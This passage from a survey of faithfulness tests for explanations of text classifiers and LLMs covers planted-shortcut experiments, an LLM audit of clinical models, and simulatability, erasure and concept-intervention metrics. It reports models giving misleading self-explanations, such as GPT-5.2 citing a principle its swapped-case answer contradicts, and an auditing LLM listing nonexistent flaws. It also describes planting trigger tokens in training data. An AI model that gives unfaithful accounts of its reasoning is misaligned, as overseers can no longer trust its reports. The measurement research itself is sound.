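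Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B, then for Gemma-2-9B.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 | 0.48 / 0.62 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.03 |
| Counterfactual Edits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
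| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 | 0.48 / 0.65 |
| Early Answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.55 / 0.37 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.39 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.55 |

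Most of these scores are close to what guessing would produce. Paraphrasing is the steadiest metric, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases, although the difference is statistically significant in only five. Filler Tokens is described in the paper's abstract as the best overall, but in this table that is true only for Qwen, not for Gemma. The scores near zero again come from metrics with yes-or-no results, which tie on almost every pair. Zaman and Srivastava compared graded and yes-or-no versions of the metrics that alter the reasoning, and the graded versions did better on every task.

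The framework also depends on whether the edit worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this using *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives a text higher probability. An edited model should assign lower perplexity to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This nearly always happened in fact-checking, but less than half the time in the analogy task, so some pairs in that task may have the wrong explanation marked as faithful. CC-SHAP's highest and lowest scores both come from the analogy task. Without it, CC-SHAP on reasoning before the answer averages 0.53 with Qwen and 0.55 with Gemma, so the apparent difference between the two models almost disappears.

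Two other checks are more encouraging. The main experiments edited the model by putting new facts in the prompt. Changing the model's parameters instead gave lower scores but a similar pattern across metrics, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. The model's own explanations also gave a similar pattern to the prepared ones. Models with 32 and 72 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size, so there is little reason to expect a larger LLM alone to improve these metrics.

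### Planting a shortcut

A *shortcut* is a clue that predicts the label in the training data without being a good reason for it, such as an actor's name in a film review. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) designed shortcuts, trained classifiers to use them, and checked whether explainers found them. Sarpong and Commey value this approach for giving a controlled record of what the model relies on, which human highlights can't provide.

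Bastings and colleagues used two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. They enlarged each set by 20%, adding texts in which invented tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, one token was enough. In another, the token counted only if a second token was also present. In a third, two tokens always appeared and their order determined the label.

They then confirmed that the models had learned the shortcut. On new texts that all contained it, BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network, were right at least 99.7% of the time. When trained on the original data instead, the same networks were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label.

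Each explainer's score is its precision, the fraction of its top k tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. An explainer that puts one token of a two-token shortcut in its top two has a precision of 0.5. The table shows precision averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Explainer | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by length | 0.98 | 0.61 |
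| Gradient, by average | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The best explainer for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM, so a result on either is weak evidence about an LLM. Small changes to an explainer's settings mattered just as much. A gradient gives a list of numbers for each token, and the first two rows differ only in how they reduce that list to one score. Using the list's vector length works well on BERT, but averaging the numbers instead cuts precision by more than half because positive and negative values cancel.

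This result also raises a doubt about the comparison with random scores. Chan and colleagues used both versions of the gradient as "relatively faithful" explanations of BERT. But on the toxic comments, Bastings and colleagues found that the averaged version ranked a single decisive token 43rd or lower on average, which may be no better than random. If so, the random explanation was the more faithful one in some of the 8,000 pairs, and even a perfect metric would have scored below 100%.

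Bastings and colleagues used planted shortcuts to test explainers, but a planted shortcut could also test an erasure metric. The metric should give a better score to a ranking that starts with the shortcut than to one that doesn't. The planted label was random, so it matched a film review's own sentiment about half the time. When they match, deleting the shortcut leaves other evidence for the same label, so the metric could give a poor score to a correct explanation. Using reviews in which the shortcut overrides the sentiment avoids this problem. Bastings and colleagues also tried such reviews, and their results for the explainers were very similar.

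### Weaker shortcuts

An invented token that always reveals the label is an extreme case. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) wanted a case closer to the accidental patterns in real data, so they put actors' names into film reviews, with one actor appearing only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to answer a classification prompt.

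When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted actor's name, GPT-2 correctly labelled 84% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54% with the name associated with negative reviews inserted. At 1%, it mislabelled every review with a misleading name. Even when only 0.1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, and one in five of those paired the name with the opposite label, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

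Weaker shortcuts are more realistic, but with them a tester can't assume that the planted clue is the main reason for every decision. In the 54% of positive reviews that GPT-2 still labelled correctly, the "negative" name didn't decide the label, so an explainer that ranked other words first may have been right. Replacing the name with a neutral one in each review would show where the original name changed the label.

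Eshuijs and colleagues also looked for the shortcut inside GPT-2 and found a few attention heads (components that move information between words) that responded to the names and pushed the output towards a label. Copying the relevant activity from a review with the "negative" actor into the same review with a random name reproduced more than half of the name's effect on accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the change in labels alone because it locates part of the computation that the name triggered.

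### An audit with planted flaws

The experiments described so far don't compare how closely an explainer agrees with its target model and how well it finds a planted reason. Liu and Yang (2026) measured both in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. The explainer was an LLM, GPT-6 Astra, and the targets were the 32 clinical models mentioned earlier. Those models used 25 measurements to predict how stroke patients would fare, so the experiment used tabular data rather than text.

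Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models and left the other eight unchanged. Some flaws made the model underestimate the risk for a group, such as women with a particular loss of vision. Some reversed the effect of a known risk factor. Others added a sudden jump in risk, for example at age 69. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times without knowing which had flaws, and each time wrote a surrogate and a separate list of problems.

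| Kind of target model | Agreement with the surrogate (mean R²) | Runs that found the planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 15 of 18 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 18 of 18 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 18 of 18 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 18 of 18 |
| All | 0.976 | 69 of 72 |

Agreement and detection were both high, but higher agreement didn't come with higher detection. GPT-6 Astra found every flaw in the neural networks, which its surrogates matched least closely, and missed one in the logistic regressions, which they matched best. One missed flaw is too few to establish a general relationship. The three runs on each model always gave the same result, so the 96% detection rate is effectively based on 24 models, and its uncertainty range is 80% to 99%.

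The missed flaw shows that a surrogate can contain a flaw that its reader, or even its author, doesn't notice. The flaw reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, changing the predicted log-odds by 0.58 on average for 18% of patients. A surrogate that ignored the reversal would have been off by about 0.10 averaged over all patients. But the average error for the eight logistic regressions was only 0.01, so even if all the error came from one of them, it would be off by only about 0.08. The surrogates must therefore have reproduced at least part of the reversal, yet GPT-6 Astra never reported it as a problem.

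A surrogate can also agree closely with a model while missing a serious flaw in it. An analyst's simpler surrogate matched every logistic regression with an R² of at least 0.968. Two of those regressions underestimated the risk for a planted subgroup, but the surrogate had no term for either subgroup. A flaw that affects a small share of patients has little effect on overall agreement, however serious it is for them.

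GPT-6 Astra also reported many false or trivial problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failures described something real but small, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the program couldn't find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. When a model did have a planted flaw, it was nearly always first on the list, but a user wouldn't know whether the model had one.

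A script written to detect three known kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws. This gave it an advantage, but the prompt had also told GPT-6 Astra to look for those kinds. The audit therefore doesn't show how well an LLM would find a flaw that nobody had thought of.

### From planted reasons to ordinary decisions

Failure on a planted reason is strong evidence against an explainer or a metric. If an explainer can't find a single token that settles the label, there is little reason to trust it with a complaint letter in which six sentences each matter a little. Success is weaker evidence, because ordinary decisions are often harder to explain. On full film reviews, the precision of Integrated Gradients on BERT, using the placeholder baseline, fell from 0.99 with one planted token to about 0.6 with two.

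Planted reasons also differ from ordinary ones in how the model acquired them. A classifier trained on thousands of examples with the same invented token probably represents that token unusually clearly, while an LLM that judges a complaint from its general knowledge of language may combine many overlapping cues. Sun notes that faithfulness labels made by such methods hold only for the task and intervention that produced them. The disagreements between Qwen and Gemma, and between BERT and the LSTM, suggest that this limit matters.

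The most relevant test would use the same LLM and the same kind of text, with sentences instead of invented tokens. A tester can do this without retraining the LLM by specifying the reason for a label in the prompt. For example, the 48 complaint letters from the earlier example that both name a debt collector and contain a threat can each be run with two prompts. One tells the LLM to answer "debt collection" if the letter names a collector, and the other if it contains a threat. The labels are the same under both prompts, but the correct explanation changes. A metric that simply favoured long sentences would score the same ranking higher both times, so it would be right on exactly half of the 96 comparisons.

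The tester would first need letters with only one of the two features, to confirm that the LLM follows each rule. Harder rules would then make the test more useful. A rule that either of two sentences can satisfy would show whether a metric handles repeated evidence, and a rule that requires both would show whether it handles sentences that matter only together. However, an LLM may process a letter differently when it applies an explicit rule than when it is asked only to choose the best label. The tester would learn more about the judgements the LLM makes without a rule if the planted rule were closer to them, but it would then be harder to confirm that the LLM is following the rule.

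## How are explanations written in words tested?

After an LLM classifies a text, a user can ask it to explain its decision. The LLM may list the decisive words or write a sentence such as "I chose 'debt collection' because the letter threatens the customer." Either is a *self-explanation*. Testers have had to adapt both tests for explanations written as sentences. Such a sentence doesn't label other texts, so a tester can't compute its label agreement, and it doesn't rank the parts of the letter, so the tester has no order in which to delete them.

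Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations are faithful. They argue that an LLM writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, without access to information about how it reached the label. Asking for an explanation can also change the label, so it is safer to ask only after the LLM has given its label.

### Predicting the model's next answer

In the adapted version of label agreement, an observer (a person or another LLM) reads the explanation and predicts the model's answers to related questions. If the explanation describes what the decision depended on, the observer should predict the answers more accurately with it than without it. Researchers call an explanation's ability to improve these predictions *simulatability*.

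Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a large test of this kind. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer then reads about a second patient, who differs in at most two features, and predicts the model's answer for that patient. It does this once with the explanation and once without. Both times it also sees the first patient's description and the model's answer. The score is

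normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with the observer's unaided accuracy in place of chance agreement.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from seven datasets, including medical records, staff records and moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. The researchers turned tables of data into short descriptions. Every question had two possible answers. Five LLMs served as observers.

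Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes records. Observers could not achieve a perfect score because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer that knew the model's most common answer to every question would have reached 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%.

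Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. The share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

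Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so roughly nine-tenths of the benefit didn't depend on a model explaining itself. Perhaps the models rely on similar reasons, or perhaps any sensible account of the task helps an observer.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge. If they are right, that would count against the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues. A simpler possibility is that training makes a model tend to use a certain rule when deciding and to cite the same rule when explaining, even if it has no information about how it made the particular decision.

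This test has the same weakness as label agreement. In the earlier set of 100 complaint letters, the LLM used only the presence of a debt collector's name, but an observer who was told that threats mattered would still have predicted 95 labels correctly. Related questions expose this error only if they include letters that have one feature without the other.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

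In an older version of the test, the observer predicts the same answer that the explanation is about. "This review is positive because it is positive" would then score perfectly. Such an explanation helps the observer only because it reveals the answer, a problem called *label leakage*.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, found that even explanations written by people usually leak. They counted a leak whenever a small language model could identify the answer from the explanation alone. By that measure, about 85% of human explanations leaked in a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% in a set of sentence pairs. They didn't consider this a fault, since a good reason often points to its conclusion, but they wanted to stop leaks from dominating the score. They therefore averaged the gain separately for the two groups and gave each group equal weight:

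leakage-adjusted score = (average gain where the explanation leaks + average gain where it doesn't) / 2

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. Accuracy rises from 60% to 90% on those texts and falls from 50% to 40% on the other ten. The ordinary gain is 0.9 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.26, but the adjusted score is (0.30 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.10.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) questions whether averaging solves the problem, especially when trivial explanations leak the label. The objection seems right. If every leaking explanation in the example only repeated the label, accuracy in that group would rise from 60% to 100%, which would add 0.20 to the adjusted score. The equal weighting also makes the score unstable when nearly all explanations leak. If 97% leak, the 30 texts in a thousand with non-leaking explanations determine half the score.

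LLM observers can also succeed without the explanation by doing the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to predict the labels that other classifiers gave to new texts. The classifiers had mislabelled half of these texts, so an observer that always gave the text's true label would have scored 50%. Given only the task and the names of the classes, observers scored above 70% on several datasets, so they independently made many of the classifiers' mistakes.

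Explanations added little to observers' scores. For a classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's explanation associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another method's explanation gave only academic words such as "Professor", as evidence against the class. Observers averaged 0.712 with both methods.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" stops observers from solving the task directly but brings leakage back. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that only revealed which class each label stood for, and it outscored all the real concept-based explanations. They recommend that such tests include a baseline like this and extra texts that the classifier got wrong.

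The design used by Mayne and colleagues is less exposed to both problems. The observer already knows the first answer and has to predict a different one, so an explanation that repeats the first answer doesn't help. The baseline also includes whatever the observer can work out without the explanation.

### Deleting the words that a model lists

Reasoning fidelity is easier to test when the self-explanation is a list of words from the text, because a tester can delete those words. The SELF-EXP method in the ProtoSurE study used importance scores from the LLM, which also rank the words.

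In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle compared the words a model listed, the words people marked and the words two attribution methods ranked. They tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on film-review sentences and on news articles that might describe forced labour. For texts a model had classified correctly, they masked the chosen words step by step and measured how much this reduced the correct answer's lead in probability over the alternative.

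The words from self-explanations produced the steepest fall, especially over the first 5% to 10% of the text. Overall, they did at least as well as the words people had marked. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output back through the network's layers, did less well on the first few words. Gradient × input, which multiplies each word's values by the output's sensitivity to them, did worse still.

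However, the comparison favoured the self-explanations. Their word lists had no order, so Brandl and Eberle ordered them by repeatedly picking the listed words whose masking lowered the model's lead the most. They did the same for the human-chosen words but kept the attribution methods' own rankings. Zhou and Shah's beam search had shown that a ranking built from measured effects can beat established methods on an erasure metric. When Brandl and Eberle masked the self-explanation's words in random order, the lead fell less. The result shows that the lists contained influential words, but not that the models could identify the most influential ones.

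A fairer comparison would delete all the listed words at once, then delete the same number of top-ranked words from a fresh copy of the text for each attribution method. It would also exclude tokens that aren't part of the text being classified, because the attribution methods often gave their highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens the prompt. The model may need these tokens to work properly, but they don't explain why it chose one label over another.

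Agreement between the models' lists and the human ones, measured by Cohen's kappa, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film-review sentences, but ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 for the news articles, depending on the model and the kind of forced labour. This agreement measures plausibility, so it can't replace the masking test.

### Changing a factor that the model names

A written explanation may mention a factor that isn't a word in the text, such as a customer's age or a threatening tone. The tester can change that factor and see whether the classifier's output changes.

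Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, score each factor in two ways:

necessity = share of trials in which the output changes when only this factor is changed

sufficiency = share of trials in which the output stays the same when this factor is kept and the other removable information is taken out

These two scores correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the erasure tests, except that higher is better for both. A factor can score high on one and zero on the other. Suppose a complaint letter names a debt collector and contains a threat, and the LLM answers "debt collection".

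| What the LLM requires for "debt collection" | Necessity of name, threat | Sufficiency of name, threat |
|---|---|---|
| The name | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Either the name or a threat | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Both the name and a threat | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In one task of the experiment, models chose a financial adviser for each of 100 invented clients, who were described by 18 features. In the other, they rated the risk of 100 invented prompts, each containing three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice. The models also named the three most influential factors in order. The experiment counted five LLMs as eight models because it tested GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort.

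| Average over the eight models | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Rank correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The explanations carried some information but often left out an influential factor. However, the last two rows are a severe test, particularly for the advisers, because they compare the strongest of 15 unnamed factors with the weakest of three named ones, and each score comes from only three trials. In the adviser task, the named factors had an average necessity of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three strongest unnamed ones. Pawar and colleagues could pick those three only after measuring all the unnamed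 factors.

The instructions may also have lowered the correlations. Each model had to consider both whether changing a factor would change the outcome and whether the factor alone would determine it, but could give only one ranking. In the adviser task, the rankings of the named factors under these two criteria had correlations of only 0.18 to 0.35, so no single ranking could have matched both well.

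GPT-5.4 was better at choosing which factors to name when it reasoned more. In the adviser task, the share of answers that left out a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The order of the named factors didn't improve as steadily.

For these explanations, the models had to pick factors from a fixed list. When they could use their own words, about 90% of the positions in the ranking changed between repeats of the same question, partly because a paraphrase counted as a change. The fixed list cut this to about 24%, which made the test repeatable, but the test didn't show how well the models would have explained themselves without a list.

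### Looking for the named concept inside the model

With an open-weight model, a tester can intervene on a concept inside the network without changing the text. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) does this for free-text explanations, using a three-step method for classifiers.

1. A second LLM reads the explanation and extracts the concepts it names, such as "business", from a prepared list.
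2. The tester locates each concept in the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the network passes from layer to layer. The average hidden state for texts without the concept is subtracted from the average for texts with it. The result is a direction that represents the concept.
3. While the model classifies the text again, the tester subtracts this direction from its hidden states, a little more strongly each time, and records the probability of the original label. If the probability changes reliably as the concept is erased, the concept has an effect.

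The explanation's score is the share of its named concepts that affected the label in the expected direction. The formulas as printed count a concept when erasing it raises the probability, which seems to be a sign error. The table gives average scores for news articles sorted by topic and for legal documents.

| Model | News, label right | News, label wrong | Legal, label right | Legal, label wrong |
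|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

Explanations of correct labels scored higher in six of the eight comparisons, but larger models didn't consistently do better. In a test adapted from Causal Diagnosticity, NeuroFaith beat two other measures in six of nine settings.

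NeuroFaith avoids unnatural texts, but subtracting a direction may produce unnatural hidden states. The direction may also encode more than the intended concept, because articles about business differ from other articles in many ways. The score also ignores omissions, so an explanation that names one influential concept and leaves out four others scores 100%. Pawar and colleagues' comparison with unnamed factors would detect these omissions.

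### When two tests give different verdicts

Whether an explanation counts as faithful can depend on the test. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two existing metrics to the self-explanations of four LLMs. On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, an average of 48.3% of explanations were faithful by one metric and unfaithful by the other. The rate was 35.8% for Mistral-7B and 54.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. Across all six datasets, the average was 50.4%.

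One metric is an edit test. The LLM makes minimal changes to its explanation so that it supports a different answer, then answers the question again with the edited explanation as context. If it switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. The other metric is a composite, which averages three scores:

- whether the explanation contains the answers to questions generated from it
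- whether the LLM changes its answer after reading a version rewritten to support another one
- whether the LLM notices that information is missing when key words are blanked out.

The composite has no natural pass mark, so Dhaini and colleagues set one at the 75th percentile for each dataset and model. This was meant to pass about the top quarter of explanations, but for Llama-3.3-70B on ECQA, 131 of 310 (42%) passed the composite and failed the edit test, not counting any that passed both. Many explanations must have tied at the cut-off.

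The disagreement rate expected by chance depends on how many explanations pass each test, so a rate near 50% doesn't by itself show that the tests agree only by chance. The published disagreement counts do set an upper limit on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. On ECQA, that limit is about 0.01 for three of the models, however many explanations passed both tests, and 0.29 for Mistral-7B. For those three models, one test's verdict was therefore almost useless for predicting the other's.

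The difference affected accuracy when Dhaini and colleagues used the highest-scoring explanations as worked examples in prompts for school maths problems. Mistral-7B's accuracy was 5.7 percentage points lower with examples selected using the composite than with randomly selected ones, and 40.5 points lower with examples selected using the edit test.

The two metrics may not measure faithfulness very well. In the published prompts, both change the explanation but not the question, so they mostly test whether the LLM follows the text in its prompt. An LLM that followed any such text would pass the edit test with every explanation, including false ones.

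### One property or several?

The argument that these tests aim to measure one property starts from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness as how accurately an explanation describes how the model reached its decision. On this view, when two tests disagree, at least one of them must measure faithfulness poorly. Bhan and colleagues reason this way when they say that tests of inputs and outputs miss the model's internal processing, and they offer NeuroFaith as a more direct measurement. Dhaini and colleagues also advise treating disagreement as measurement uncertainty, although they think their two metrics probably capture different aspects of faithfulness.

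The strongest argument for treating faithfulness as several properties is that tests can disagree even when none of them is wrong. Suppose a letter contains both a collector's name and a threat, and either is enough for the label "debt collection". An explanation that cites both is completely accurate, yet each factor has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. More trials or a better model wouldn't change these scores, because they measure different things about the same decision. Prediction by an observer measures whether the explanation applies to other cases. An explanation could identify exactly what decided one letter and still be too specific to help an observer predict the label of the next.

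Herrewijnen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that tests which alter the input don't suit self-explanations at all. Besides the problems with deletion described earlier, they point out that LLMs can give different answers to the same prompt. They also want researchers to judge whether an explanation helps people act, but they don't propose usefulness as a substitute for faithfulness, since nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Repeated trials and control edits can reduce some of these problems, so their objection seems a better reason to improve the tests than to abandon them.

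"Faithfulness" seems to cover several measurable properties, and a report should name the one it measured. But the 48% figure is only weak evidence that there are several. The edit test closely resembles one of the composite's three parts, so the two metrics should have agreed more often if both were reliable. Dhaini and colleagues also ran the models at their default settings, which usually allow some randomness, so a second run could have changed some verdicts. Running each metric twice on the same explanations would show how many. If a metric's verdicts differed between runs almost as often as they differed from the other metric's, the disagreement between the metrics would be little help in deciding whether faithfulness is one property or several.
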